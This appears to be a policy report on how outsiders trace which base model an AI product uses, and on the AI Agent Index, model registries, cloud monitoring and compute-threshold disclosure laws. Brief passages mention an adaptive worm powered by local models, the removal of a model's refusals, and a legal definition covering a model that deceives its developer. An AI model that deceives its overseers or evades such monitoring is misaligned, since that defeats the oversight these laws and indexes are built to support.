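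Fynn found Composer 2's origin through a name that Cursor had left in its API responses. Without that name, outsiders would have had much weaker evidence.

Someone who holds the weights of two models can compare them directly for signs that they are related. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so related models often remain similar, though heavier training makes the similarity weaker. But Cursor doesn't publish Composer's weights, so only the company or an auditor with access can use this method.

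A shared tokenizer is a good clue, but not proof, that a developer built on another company's model. A developer can use another company's tokenizer with weights it trained from scratch. It can also replace a borrowed model's tokenizer and train the model to use the new one.

A model's behaviour is even less reliable evidence. Further training can change its style, its mistakes and the name it gives when a user asks what it is. Distillation can make two unrelated models sound alike. A model that calls itself Claude might have Claude's answers in its training data without sharing any of Claude's weights.

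The problem gets worse as a model passes through more companies. Moonshot published K2.5, Fireworks hosted it, Cursor trained it further, and Cursor's customers used the result to write their own software. Each company may know only its immediate supplier. Even some Moonshot staff apparently didn't know about the arrangement with Fireworks.

### The House chairmen's report

In April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives asked Anysphere and Airbnb about their use of Chinese models (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). They added the delivery company DoorDash to the inquiry in July. On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published their findings and warned that American businesses could become dependent on Chinese AI, as many telecoms companies had on Huawei equipment.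 Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

Airbnb told the committees that it uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each used at least $5,000 of computing. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

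The chairmen also found that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are only a rough measure of use. The report doesn't appear to accuse Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor of breaking the law.

DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. That is much easier than removing radio equipment from thousands of towers. The chairmen's argument about traceability is stronger, because a company can find a radio by looking for it but may not know that a product it bought contains a renamed model.

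None of the three companies immediately responded to requests for comment for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the chairmen and predicted that companies would keep ignoring security to save money upfront.

Opponents of restrictions had already made their case in the summer, when Kimi K3 set off a debate over banning Chinese open models. A group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies urged the White House not to restrict access to these models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta warned that premature rules for open models would stifle competition and push innovation overseas, according to *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

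Renting a model from an American company has its own risks. According to 王, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide for 18 days. 王 argues that fear of losing access, or of a sudden price rise, has pushed companies such as Cursor, the legal AI firm Harvey and Thomson Reuters towards models they can download. Cursor made its choice months before the June shutdown, but the shutdown gave other companies a good reason to follow. Government restrictions on closed models may therefore lead some users to switch to models the government can't control.

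### What oversight of systems and clouds would require

The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi on the first day. But the list depends on every supplier being honest, and it wouldn't show what the finished product can do.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that companies whose systems are much more capable than the models they are built on should test those systems and add safeguards, as model developers do. They call this system governance. It wouldn't apply to most products. A language-learning app built on another company's model, for example, doesn't advance the frontier, so requiring tests for dangerous abilities would waste time.

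A regulator has to find the few products that matter. It could run each system and the underlying model alone on the same tests and look for a large difference, such as the 23 points between Poetiq and Gemini 3 Pro. That would require access to a huge number of products, or a rule requiring companies to run the comparison themselves. Surveys of agent builders could help narrow the search. The model's developer would also need to explain what it had tested, so that companies building on the model knew what was left to check.

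Cloud governance would involve the companies that own the computers. Goemans and colleagues discuss three methods:

- A cloud company could verify who its customers are, as banks do.
- It could use automated filters to look for signs of misuse, such as work on a pathogen, and keep only the records that a filter flags.
- It could watch for unusual patterns of computation, which reveal less about a customer's private data.

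They think the methods would work best in combination. A filter's warning together with a sudden rise in computing use might justify checking the records, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason for the work. But privacy law and customers' contracts could prevent this, and the cloud companies would have to cooperate. Customers who rent bare machines and run their own software are especially hard to monitor without new technology for inspecting encrypted work.

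Many worrying uses may also be too small to notice. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, including Poetiq's. The attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 each. Neither sum would stand out among a large cloud company's bills.

Cursor's work would have been easier to detect, because Fireworks hosted its reinforcement learning and must have known which base model Cursor was using. A rule could require hosts to report the base model whenever a customer does a large training run, which they could do without reading the customer's data. The rule would not cover a company that downloads the weights and trains them on its own machines.

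## The AI Agent Index: an attempt to list who builds agents

A regulator who wants to test the few agents that matter needs to know who builds them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to find out from public information. Their survey, published in February 2026 and revised in May, describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The team had no legal powers and ran no experiments, so its results show roughly what any careful outsider could learn.

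### How 95 candidates became 30 agents

The researchers asked AI search tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the most significant agents, which gave them 95 candidates. They checked the list against other lists and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. To enter the Index, an agent had to meet three sets of criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agency (all of these) | Does most of a task independently; plans towards a broad goal, making at least three tool calls by itself; can change things in its environment; adapts to related tasks |
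| Impact (any one of these) | At least 10,000 Google searches or 20,000 GitHub stars; a developer worth at least $1 billion; a developer in a recognised safety or transparency group |
| Practicality (all of these) | The public can get it; it works without software engineering; it does general-purpose work |

GitHub is a site where programmers share code and use stars to bookmark projects they like. The recognised groups include the Frontier Model Forum and the companies that signed either an international or a Chinese set of safety commitments.

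Seven of the authors then filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as the company's legal name, the models the agent uses and whether a user can stop it. Each author took certain fields for all 30 agents to keep the standard consistent, and a colleague checked every entry. The Index records developers' statements about their agents' safety features, but the team did not test whether those features work.

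On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent their drafts to the developers and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% responded, and only four gave substantive comments. The AI Agent Index therefore uses "None found" where the researchers found no public information, and "None" only where they confirmed that something doesn't exist. A company marked "None found" may have tested its agent thoroughly in private.

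### What the public record shows

Developers publish much more about what their agents do and cost than about how safe they are. Eight of the index's 45 fields concern safety, including protective measures, testing and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields, compared with 92 of the 1,110 entries in the other 37 fields.

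For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Manus and Kimi OK Computer, Moonshot's agent, each had information in one.

The Index grades autonomy on a five-level scale, from agents the user directs to agents the user can only watch. The project's website, AI Agent Index, counts 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy and finds safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Four may be an overcount, because the Claude Code entry cites tests from the system card (a published safety and evaluation document) of the model Opus 4.5, and one of the paper's case studies counts only two agents with their own system card.

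Some of the figures have changed since the first version. In February, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 198 empty fields and five agents with known security incidents. The revised paper reports 227 and eight. Browser agents originally had the largest share of missing safety information, just ahead of business agents, but in the revision business agents are ahead, with 66% to browser agents' 60%. The main results still hold, but small differences between groups of agents don't mean much.

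Companies incorporated in the United States built 21 of the agents, and companies incorporated in China built five. Outside China, nearly all the agents depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Leon Staufer, who led the update, points out in the Cambridge announcement that a price change or a fault in one model could affect hundreds of agents, but that this dependence also makes evaluation and monitoring easier. A monitor with the cooperation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could learn a lot about the best-known agents.

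That finding may not hold for less famous agents. The Index depends on developers to disclose which models they use, and Cursor at first didn't. It also leaves out internal systems such as Airbnb's customised Qwen models. Because it is an annual snapshot, it can miss even a widely used product for months. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that Meta's Muse, a system for agents released in September 2026, quickly attracted more than four million users.

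### A small company that the rules leave out

A hypothetical ten-person company worth $50 million has an agent that finds flaws in the software that controls power stations, writes exploits for them and works for days without help. The company sells the agent privately to a dozen customers, who use it to test their own equipment.

This agent would meet all the agency criteria, since it plans, acts on other systems and adapts to different equipment. But it would fail every impact criterion. Few people search for it, its code isn't on GitHub, the company is worth far less than $1 billion, and it belongs to none of the recognised groups. The agent would also fail the practicality criteria, because the public can't buy it and it does only one kind of work.

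If investors valued the company at $1 billion, the agent would have enough impact but would still be too private and too specialised for the index. If the company also opened sales to the public, the agent would still be excluded for being too specialised. The researchers probably wouldn't have found the company anyway, since one of their search prompts asked for agents "used by many people or from notable companies".

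The rules leave out real companies too. Of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Poetiq and Cursor's owner Anysphere, only Z.ai and Moonshot have an agent in the Index. Cursor, the legal agent Harvey and the coding agent Devin were among the 95 candidates, but none made the final list, probably because of the general-purpose rule. The Index includes Claude Code because it can do many other jobs by writing code, but leaves out GitHub Copilot as a tool for coding only. Poetiq wasn't a candidate, although it had announced its ARC record six weeks before the cutoff.

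Excluding specialised agents makes sense in a guide to products that affect many people, but it leaves a serious gap for anyone monitoring the frontier, because a small company is more likely to reach the frontier in one field than in all of them. The rules also exclude agents that the largest AI companies use only internally, which Staufer and colleagues acknowledge are much harder to get information about.

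### Why the researchers chose depth

Staufer and colleagues studied a few agents closely because they expected the most widely used ones to have the greatest effect and preferred careful human work to broad coverage. They suggest that language models with search tools could cover more agents in future.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), was broader. It described 67 agents as of the end of 2024, with 33 fields of information for each. It set no minimum for popularity or company value, and it included agents for scientific research and robotics. Academic groups had built 18 of the 67. The ten-person company's agent might have qualified if the researchers had heard of it and judged its range of tasks wide enough. They found the work difficult because the field is varied and poorly documented, and they advised later projects to limit either breadth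 or depth.

The change of method makes it hard to judge progress between the two editions. In the first, 13 of the 67 agents (19%) had a public safety policy, while in the second, half had a published safety or trust framework. That could reflect better practice, but the second edition also favours large companies, which are more likely to publish such documents. Only nine fields are the same in both editions. The fall in the response rate, from 36% to 23%, may also come from the change in selection, since academics had been more willing to reply.

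The directory AIAgentsList.com lists more than 600 agents and products, twenty times as many as the current Index. DokeyAI's *AI Agents List* says that the directory depends on users to submit new agents and that their quality may vary a lot. A start-up looking for customers has a good reason to submit its product, but the imaginary power-station company does not, so even a directory ten times larger might not include it.

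UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* counted tools instead of agents. The institute monitored public collections of connectors, which are software that links agents to things such as calendars, web browsers and payment systems through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It found 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that let an agent act, not just read or analyse, rose from 24% of monthly downloads to 65% in 16 months. The number of connectors that can make payments grew from 46 to more than 1,200 during 2025.

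This method can detect a trend across thousands of small builders within weeks, which no hand-made index could do. But it doesn't show which agents use a tool or who runs them, and it misses companies that write their own private tools.

### Who is responsible for an agent

Listing an agent's developer doesn't settle who is responsible for what the agent does. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers build their own agents with Breeze. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the templates and connections, and the customer decides what the agent may do and what triggers it.

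Suppose a shop builds a Breeze agent that emails customers whenever their order changes, and the agent starts sending people's details to the wrong addresses. OpenAI tested its model, but not this agent. HubSpot couldn't have tested every agent its customers might build. The shop may have let the agent send emails without approval, but it can't inspect the model to find out why the agent went wrong. Each company controls part of the system, and none can see all of it. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent once it is running.

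OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent has a much simpler chain. OpenAI makes the model and scaffold and runs the virtual computer the agent works on, so it can test them together. It still doesn't control the user's instructions or the websites the agent visits.

In Staufer's view, many developers "tick the AI safety box" by describing the underlying model and disclosing little about the agent. Testing only the model can give buyers and regulators false confidence, because it doesn't measure the effects of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, or any gain from a scaffold like Poetiq's. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose between models from different providers, so the finished agent can change even if its builder changes nothing.

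Outsiders often can't trace an agent back to its builder. Six of the agents appear to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Developers of seven agents publish technical details that a website can use to recognise them, but only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. If an agent damages a website, the owner may not even know that an agent was involved.

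### What a compulsory registry would add

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that governments require developers to register frontier models before deployment. An entry would name the developer and describe the model's size, training compute, data, security and test results. Developers would confirm or update it twice a year. The government could fine those that didn't comply, and businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered. Casper and colleagues suggested adding agents to such registries.

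For agents, the clearest benefit of a registry would be complete answers. The developers that ignored the Index's emails would have to reply to a government and say whether they had tested an agent. The registry could also hold confidential information that no academic would get, and it would give officials somebody to call when an agent caused harm.

The ten-person company would still appear only if the law covered it. McKernon and colleagues would decide which models to include mainly by size, compute and training data, but a company that rents its model has not trained one. They do warn that specialised AI can be dangerous in high-risk fields even below those thresholds. A rule for such fields could apply to the company, though officials would have to define the fields in advance, and small businesses would have more paperwork.

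*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a plan by the legal scholar Werbach that would vary the burden of registering an agent by tier. Basic registration would give an agent only a unique identifier. The next tier would record its purpose, the company responsible for it, the data it can use and its level of autonomy, in return for some legal protection. The top tier would also require a bond, which is money set aside in case something goes wrong.

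A registry also needs a way to catch builders who don't sign up. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that businesses should have to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it, as banks check their customers. An unregistered agent would then struggle to buy or sell anything. This could work well for shopping and finance, but an agent can break into a network without going through a credential check.

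Registered builders could also give false information. The US backs its register of organisations that handle certain dangerous substances with inspections and background checks, and an agent registry might need something similar. Even an honest entry could soon be out of date, because a company like Poetiq can switch models within hours, while McKernon and colleagues' schedule would allow six months between updates. Officials would still have to test the agents that worried them.

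Governments have only begun to try this. The EU requires registration of certain high-risk AI systems, but *Law at the Speed of AI* says this probably leaves out most agents. China issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says they call for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, however, the guidelines only ask officials to "explore" such platforms. Singapore's cybersecurity agency wants each organisation to keep a register of the agents it trusts, according to *AI Identity* (2026). These registers would help organisations control their own networks, but they wouldn't give the government a national list.

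Some agents have no company behind them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a malicious program that copies itself from one device to the next) that could change its strategy as it spread. A criminal wouldn't register such a program, and it needs no account with a model provider. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent incident reporting to cover open models and agents as well as the largest developers' systems. The earliest warning of such a worm may be a report from one of its first victims.

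## Disclosure laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU: who falls below the thresholds

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require some developers to disclose what they build and how they manage its risks. All four laws rely mainly on training compute to determine which models are advanced enough to cover. They therefore miss many developers that reach similar capabilities later and at lower cost, and they barely apply to companies that build agents on other developers' models.

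| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption |
| Revenue that brings heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No revenue test |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
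| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |

### The three state laws

California's SB 53, reproduced by the AI law archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional obligations.

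Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. For each new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Officials can therefore learn something about models stronger than any yet released, but the public can't request those summaries.

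California's law counts an event as an incident only if it involves death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's ability to write working exploits isn't an incident by itself. California can fine only large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation, so a small company that trained a frontier model would have reporting duties but couldn't be fined for violating them.

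New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's definitions and most of its duties but adds a register of large frontier developers. These developers must name their main owners and a contact person, renew the entry every two years, and pay $1,000 for each day they fail to file. The state will publish the list. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's regulators can also write further rules themselves, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

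Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed also has a register, starting in 2027, and requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have no financial ties to the developer and must be allowed to read unredacted documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference from the other two states' laws. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including its own framework, but the act doesn't require anyone to measure independently what the model can do.

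The New York and Illinois registers resemble the compulsory registry that McKernon and colleagues wanted, but they will list companies rather than agents, and governments already know about those companies.

### The EU's two levels

The EU AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

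The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they can give this notice before training starts. None of the state laws gives officials such early notice of a particular model.

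A developer above the 10²⁵ threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, though it can't use its safety measures as the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that full enforcement, including fines, began on 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

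Designation lets the EU deal with a capable model that took little compute to train, but officials first have to find out about the model.

### Working out DeepSeek V4 Pro's training compute

A developer knows how much compute it used. Outsiders usually estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter.

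V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so every token of training costs about 294 billion operations. At that rate it would take about 34 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 340 trillion to reach 10²⁶. DeepSeek reported 33 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is 3% below the EU's threshold and about a tenth of the American one.

The formula covers only pretraining, but the EU counts all the compute that goes into a model, including post-training. The work on V4 Pro's expert models probably took it past 10²⁵, which required only one trillion more tokens' worth of training. V4 Pro almost certainly didn't reach 10²⁶, since post-training would have had to use more than nine times as much compute as pretraining.

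The formula also leaves out the compute a model uses to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. It excludes failed runs, the compute used to generate artificial training data, the compute that went into any stronger model whose answers the developer copied, and the compute used to run the finished model.

The estimate should count only the parameters V4 Pro uses to process each token, because the others add no computation. It is easy to use the total of 1.6 trillion by mistake, which gives 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the American threshold.

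### Which developers the laws cover

The table applies the thresholds to the developers in the earlier cases and to OpenAI. Much of it is uncertain because developers rarely publish a training compute total that includes post-training.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue | State laws | EU systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V4 Pro) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ for pretraining; the rest unknown | Unknown | Almost certainly not covered | Probably covered, by a small margin |
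| Z.ai (GLM-5.3) | Total unknown | $105 million in 2025 | Probably not covered; lighter duties if it were | Unknown |
| Moonshot (Kimi K3) | About 2 × 10²⁵ if K3 had as many tokens as V4 Pro; actual total unknown | Unknown | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Poetiq (ARC solver) | None for the solver itself | Unknown | Not covered | Not covered; Google answers for Gemini |
| Cursor (Composer 2.5) | Nearly six times its Kimi base; total unknown | About $167 million a month in March 2026 | Probably not covered, despite its revenue | Provider of a modified model; systemic risk unknown |
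| OpenAI | Exact totals unknown; at least one model presumably above 10²⁶ | Far above $500 million | Covered, with the heavier duties | Covered |

K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would have needed 16 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ and 160 trillion to reach 10²⁶.

If these estimates are right, the three state laws don't apply to any of the five smaller developers, so they don't require DeepSeek to publish a safety framework for V4 Pro or Moonshot to assess K3's hacking skills. CAISI and UK AISI learned about those skills by testing the models themselves.

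OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of the best models in the world when it came out, but Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts it below the state threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI still endorsed the Illinois bill and designed its governance framework to fit all three states' rules.

### When a company modifies someone else's model

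The state laws count the compute from the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. This is simple to apply when a company improves its own model. If Z.ai had trained its base model with just under 10²⁶ FLOP, the extra training behind GLM-5.3 could have pushed the total over the threshold.

The wording is harder to apply to Cursor, which started from Moonshot's weights. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. The natural reading is that Cursor would count only its own compute. Under that reading, a company could one day download an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fine-tune it to be better at hacking, and have no duties as a frontier developer. Illinois's definition is shorter and leaves more room for argument.

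Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't know or estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. In most cases, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider has the full set of duties.

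Cursor far exceeds the Commission's compute threshold for modified models. By its own account, it added about three times the compute of the Kimi base for Composer 2, or about nine times what the rule requires, and even more for Composer 2.5. In July 2025, eight months before Composer 2 came out, the Commission wrote that few modifications might yet meet the criterion and that it was looking ahead.

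Composer 2.5's total compute is about 6.7 times that of its base model, so it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP if the base took more than 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines are unclear on whether a developer that modifies a model should add the original model's compute to its own when the original was below the threshold.

Most fine-tuning uses much less compute than Cursor's. Someone who removes GLM-5.2's refusals may use far less than a third of the model's training compute, and so wouldn't become a provider. Yet that change could matter more for safety than months of training on code.

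Distillation is another gap. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill that New York's legislature first passed would have counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. The final act has no such clause. The original bill applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, so it wouldn't have covered a small start-up, but it might have covered Moonshot if the American accusations about Kimi K3 are true.

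Hochul had objected that the bill as a whole would burden developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The distillation clause would have been hard to enforce, because a state regulator would have needed proof of the copying.

### Reach over foreign developers

California's SB 53 has no explicit territorial limit, so it can cover developers outside the state. New York's act covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Crowell & Moring conclude that all three state laws reach any developer whose frontier models are available to users in those states, which in practice means every major developer in the world. For now this makes little difference to the Chinese developers, because their models appear to be too small to meet the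 thresholds.

The EU rules also bind foreign companies, probably including the Chinese developers. Uploading weights to a public site counts as placing a model on the European market, and the company that made the model is responsible, not the site. A foreign developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this unless the model has systemic risk, in which case every duty applies. DeepSeek therefore needs a European representative and has to evaluate V4 Pro's risks if the model's total training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP, but an open licence may excuse it from both if the total is lower.

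If a foreign developer's terms clearly exclude the EU, any company that then builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes responsible for the model instead of the developer. This prevents a gap in the law, but it could put heavy duties on a small software company that knows very little about how the developer trained the model.

Enforcement is a separate problem. A regulator can fine a company with offices or paying customers in its territory, but it has much less power over a company in Beijing that releases its model weights for free.

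### The case for high thresholds

High thresholds limit the requirements to the companies best able to meet them. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A framework, quarterly assessments and an audit require specialist staff, whom a large laboratory already has and a start-up would have to hire. Regulators also have few such specialists, and supervising small companies leaves them less time for the most dangerous models.

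A compute threshold is also predictable. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect guide to capability, but points out that it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can make this estimate before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for capabilities.

California's act states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. From 2027 the Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

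### The case against fixed compute numbers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue, as Barnett does, that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding because it had learned to reason for longer before answering. Training it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

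Training compute, the measure behind these thresholds, is expected to become harder to define. When laws first used compute thresholds, pretraining took about 99% of the total. By 2025 observers put post-training at 10 to 20%, and Cursor's figures suggest it can now account for most of the compute. Regulators have to decide whether to count failed runs and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. If states decide differently, the same model could be covered in one state but not in another. Companies would also have a reason to stop just below the threshold, and checking whether they had done so would take up officials' time without making anyone safer.

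A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models while missing others it should cover. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models cross it. Crowell & Moring cite unnamed analysts who forecast that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in mid-2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update that threshold, but as of April 2026 it hadn't committed to doing so.

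Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities, eventually to below the threshold. Suppose a model first reaches some ability with 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, as the older estimate suggests, another developer could match the ability with under 10²⁶ FLOP after about two years. At MIRI's median estimate of 16-fold a year, it would take ten months.

Raising the threshold would exclude ordinary models but also leave out more of the capable ones. Lowering the state laws' threshold to 10²⁵ would probably bring in V4 Pro and K3, along with many models that are no longer remarkable. The EU combines a low threshold with a right to object and a power to designate. This is more flexible than a single number, but it needs officials who can judge capabilities well.

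### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would aim the rules at developers. Their sample wording would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare this with banking, where products change too fast for regulators to approve each one and many rules depend on the size of the institution.

Officials would no longer have to decide what counts as a new model. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found, whether it came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a better scaffold. The rules could also cover risks not tied to any one model, such as weak protection against spies or the theft of a valuable algorithm. A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat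 related companies as one.

The state laws are already partly of this kind, since the heavier duties depend on a company's revenue and its framework must cover how it governs itself. But revenue matters only if the company trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe such hybrids as a possible step towards their own proposal.

A spending threshold would affect smaller developers differently than a compute threshold would. Cursor's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year in March 2026, so it might well spend enough to qualify even if no Composer model ever crosses a compute threshold, but Poetiq would not spend enough. Z.ai publishes its accounts because it is listed on a stock exchange, but an American regulator would struggle to check what DeepSeek or Moonshot spends.

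Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the $1 billion threshold, but they reply that the most advanced developers will still pose their own risks and need rules. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for the dangerous systems behind the frontier. They add that restricting who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They prefer large investments in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

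### A small company with a very capable agent

Almost none of these rules would apply to the ten-person company from the discussion of the AI Agent Index, whose agent finds and exploits flaws in power-station software. How much anyone else has to disclose depends on where the company gets its model.

If a company builds its agent on a frontier model rented from OpenAI, the state laws require OpenAI to assess catastrophic risks from the model and report critical incidents. OpenAI may know nothing about the company's scaffold, and the laws don't require the company to describe it. If the agent runs on GLM-5.2, probably no one involved has any duties under the state laws. California encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but doesn't require it.

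In Europe, light fine-tuning wouldn't make the company a model provider, and the Commission can designate general-purpose models but not scaffolds. The company could still have duties as the provider of an AI system, depending on what the system is for. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that since July 2026 the EU's AI Office has had exclusive responsibility for a system when the same provider makes both the system and the model. That includes ChatGPT Agent but not a start-up's agent built on somebody else's model.

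Lower compute thresholds wouldn't cover the company, because it hardly trains anything. A spending threshold low enough to include a company of ten people would include almost every software firm that develops AI. A rule based on capability could cover the company, for example by applying to any system that can attack industrial equipment without human help. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a rule would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. An outside tester could look for them instead, but only if someone told the tester that the agent exists.

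## US voluntary testing: which developers are examined, and when

No federal law requires developers to submit their models for testing. The US government tests models that companies volunteer, nearly all of them from large American laboratories, and models that anyone can download or rent. Officials therefore usually test a smaller developer's model after its public release.

### The order of 2 June 2026

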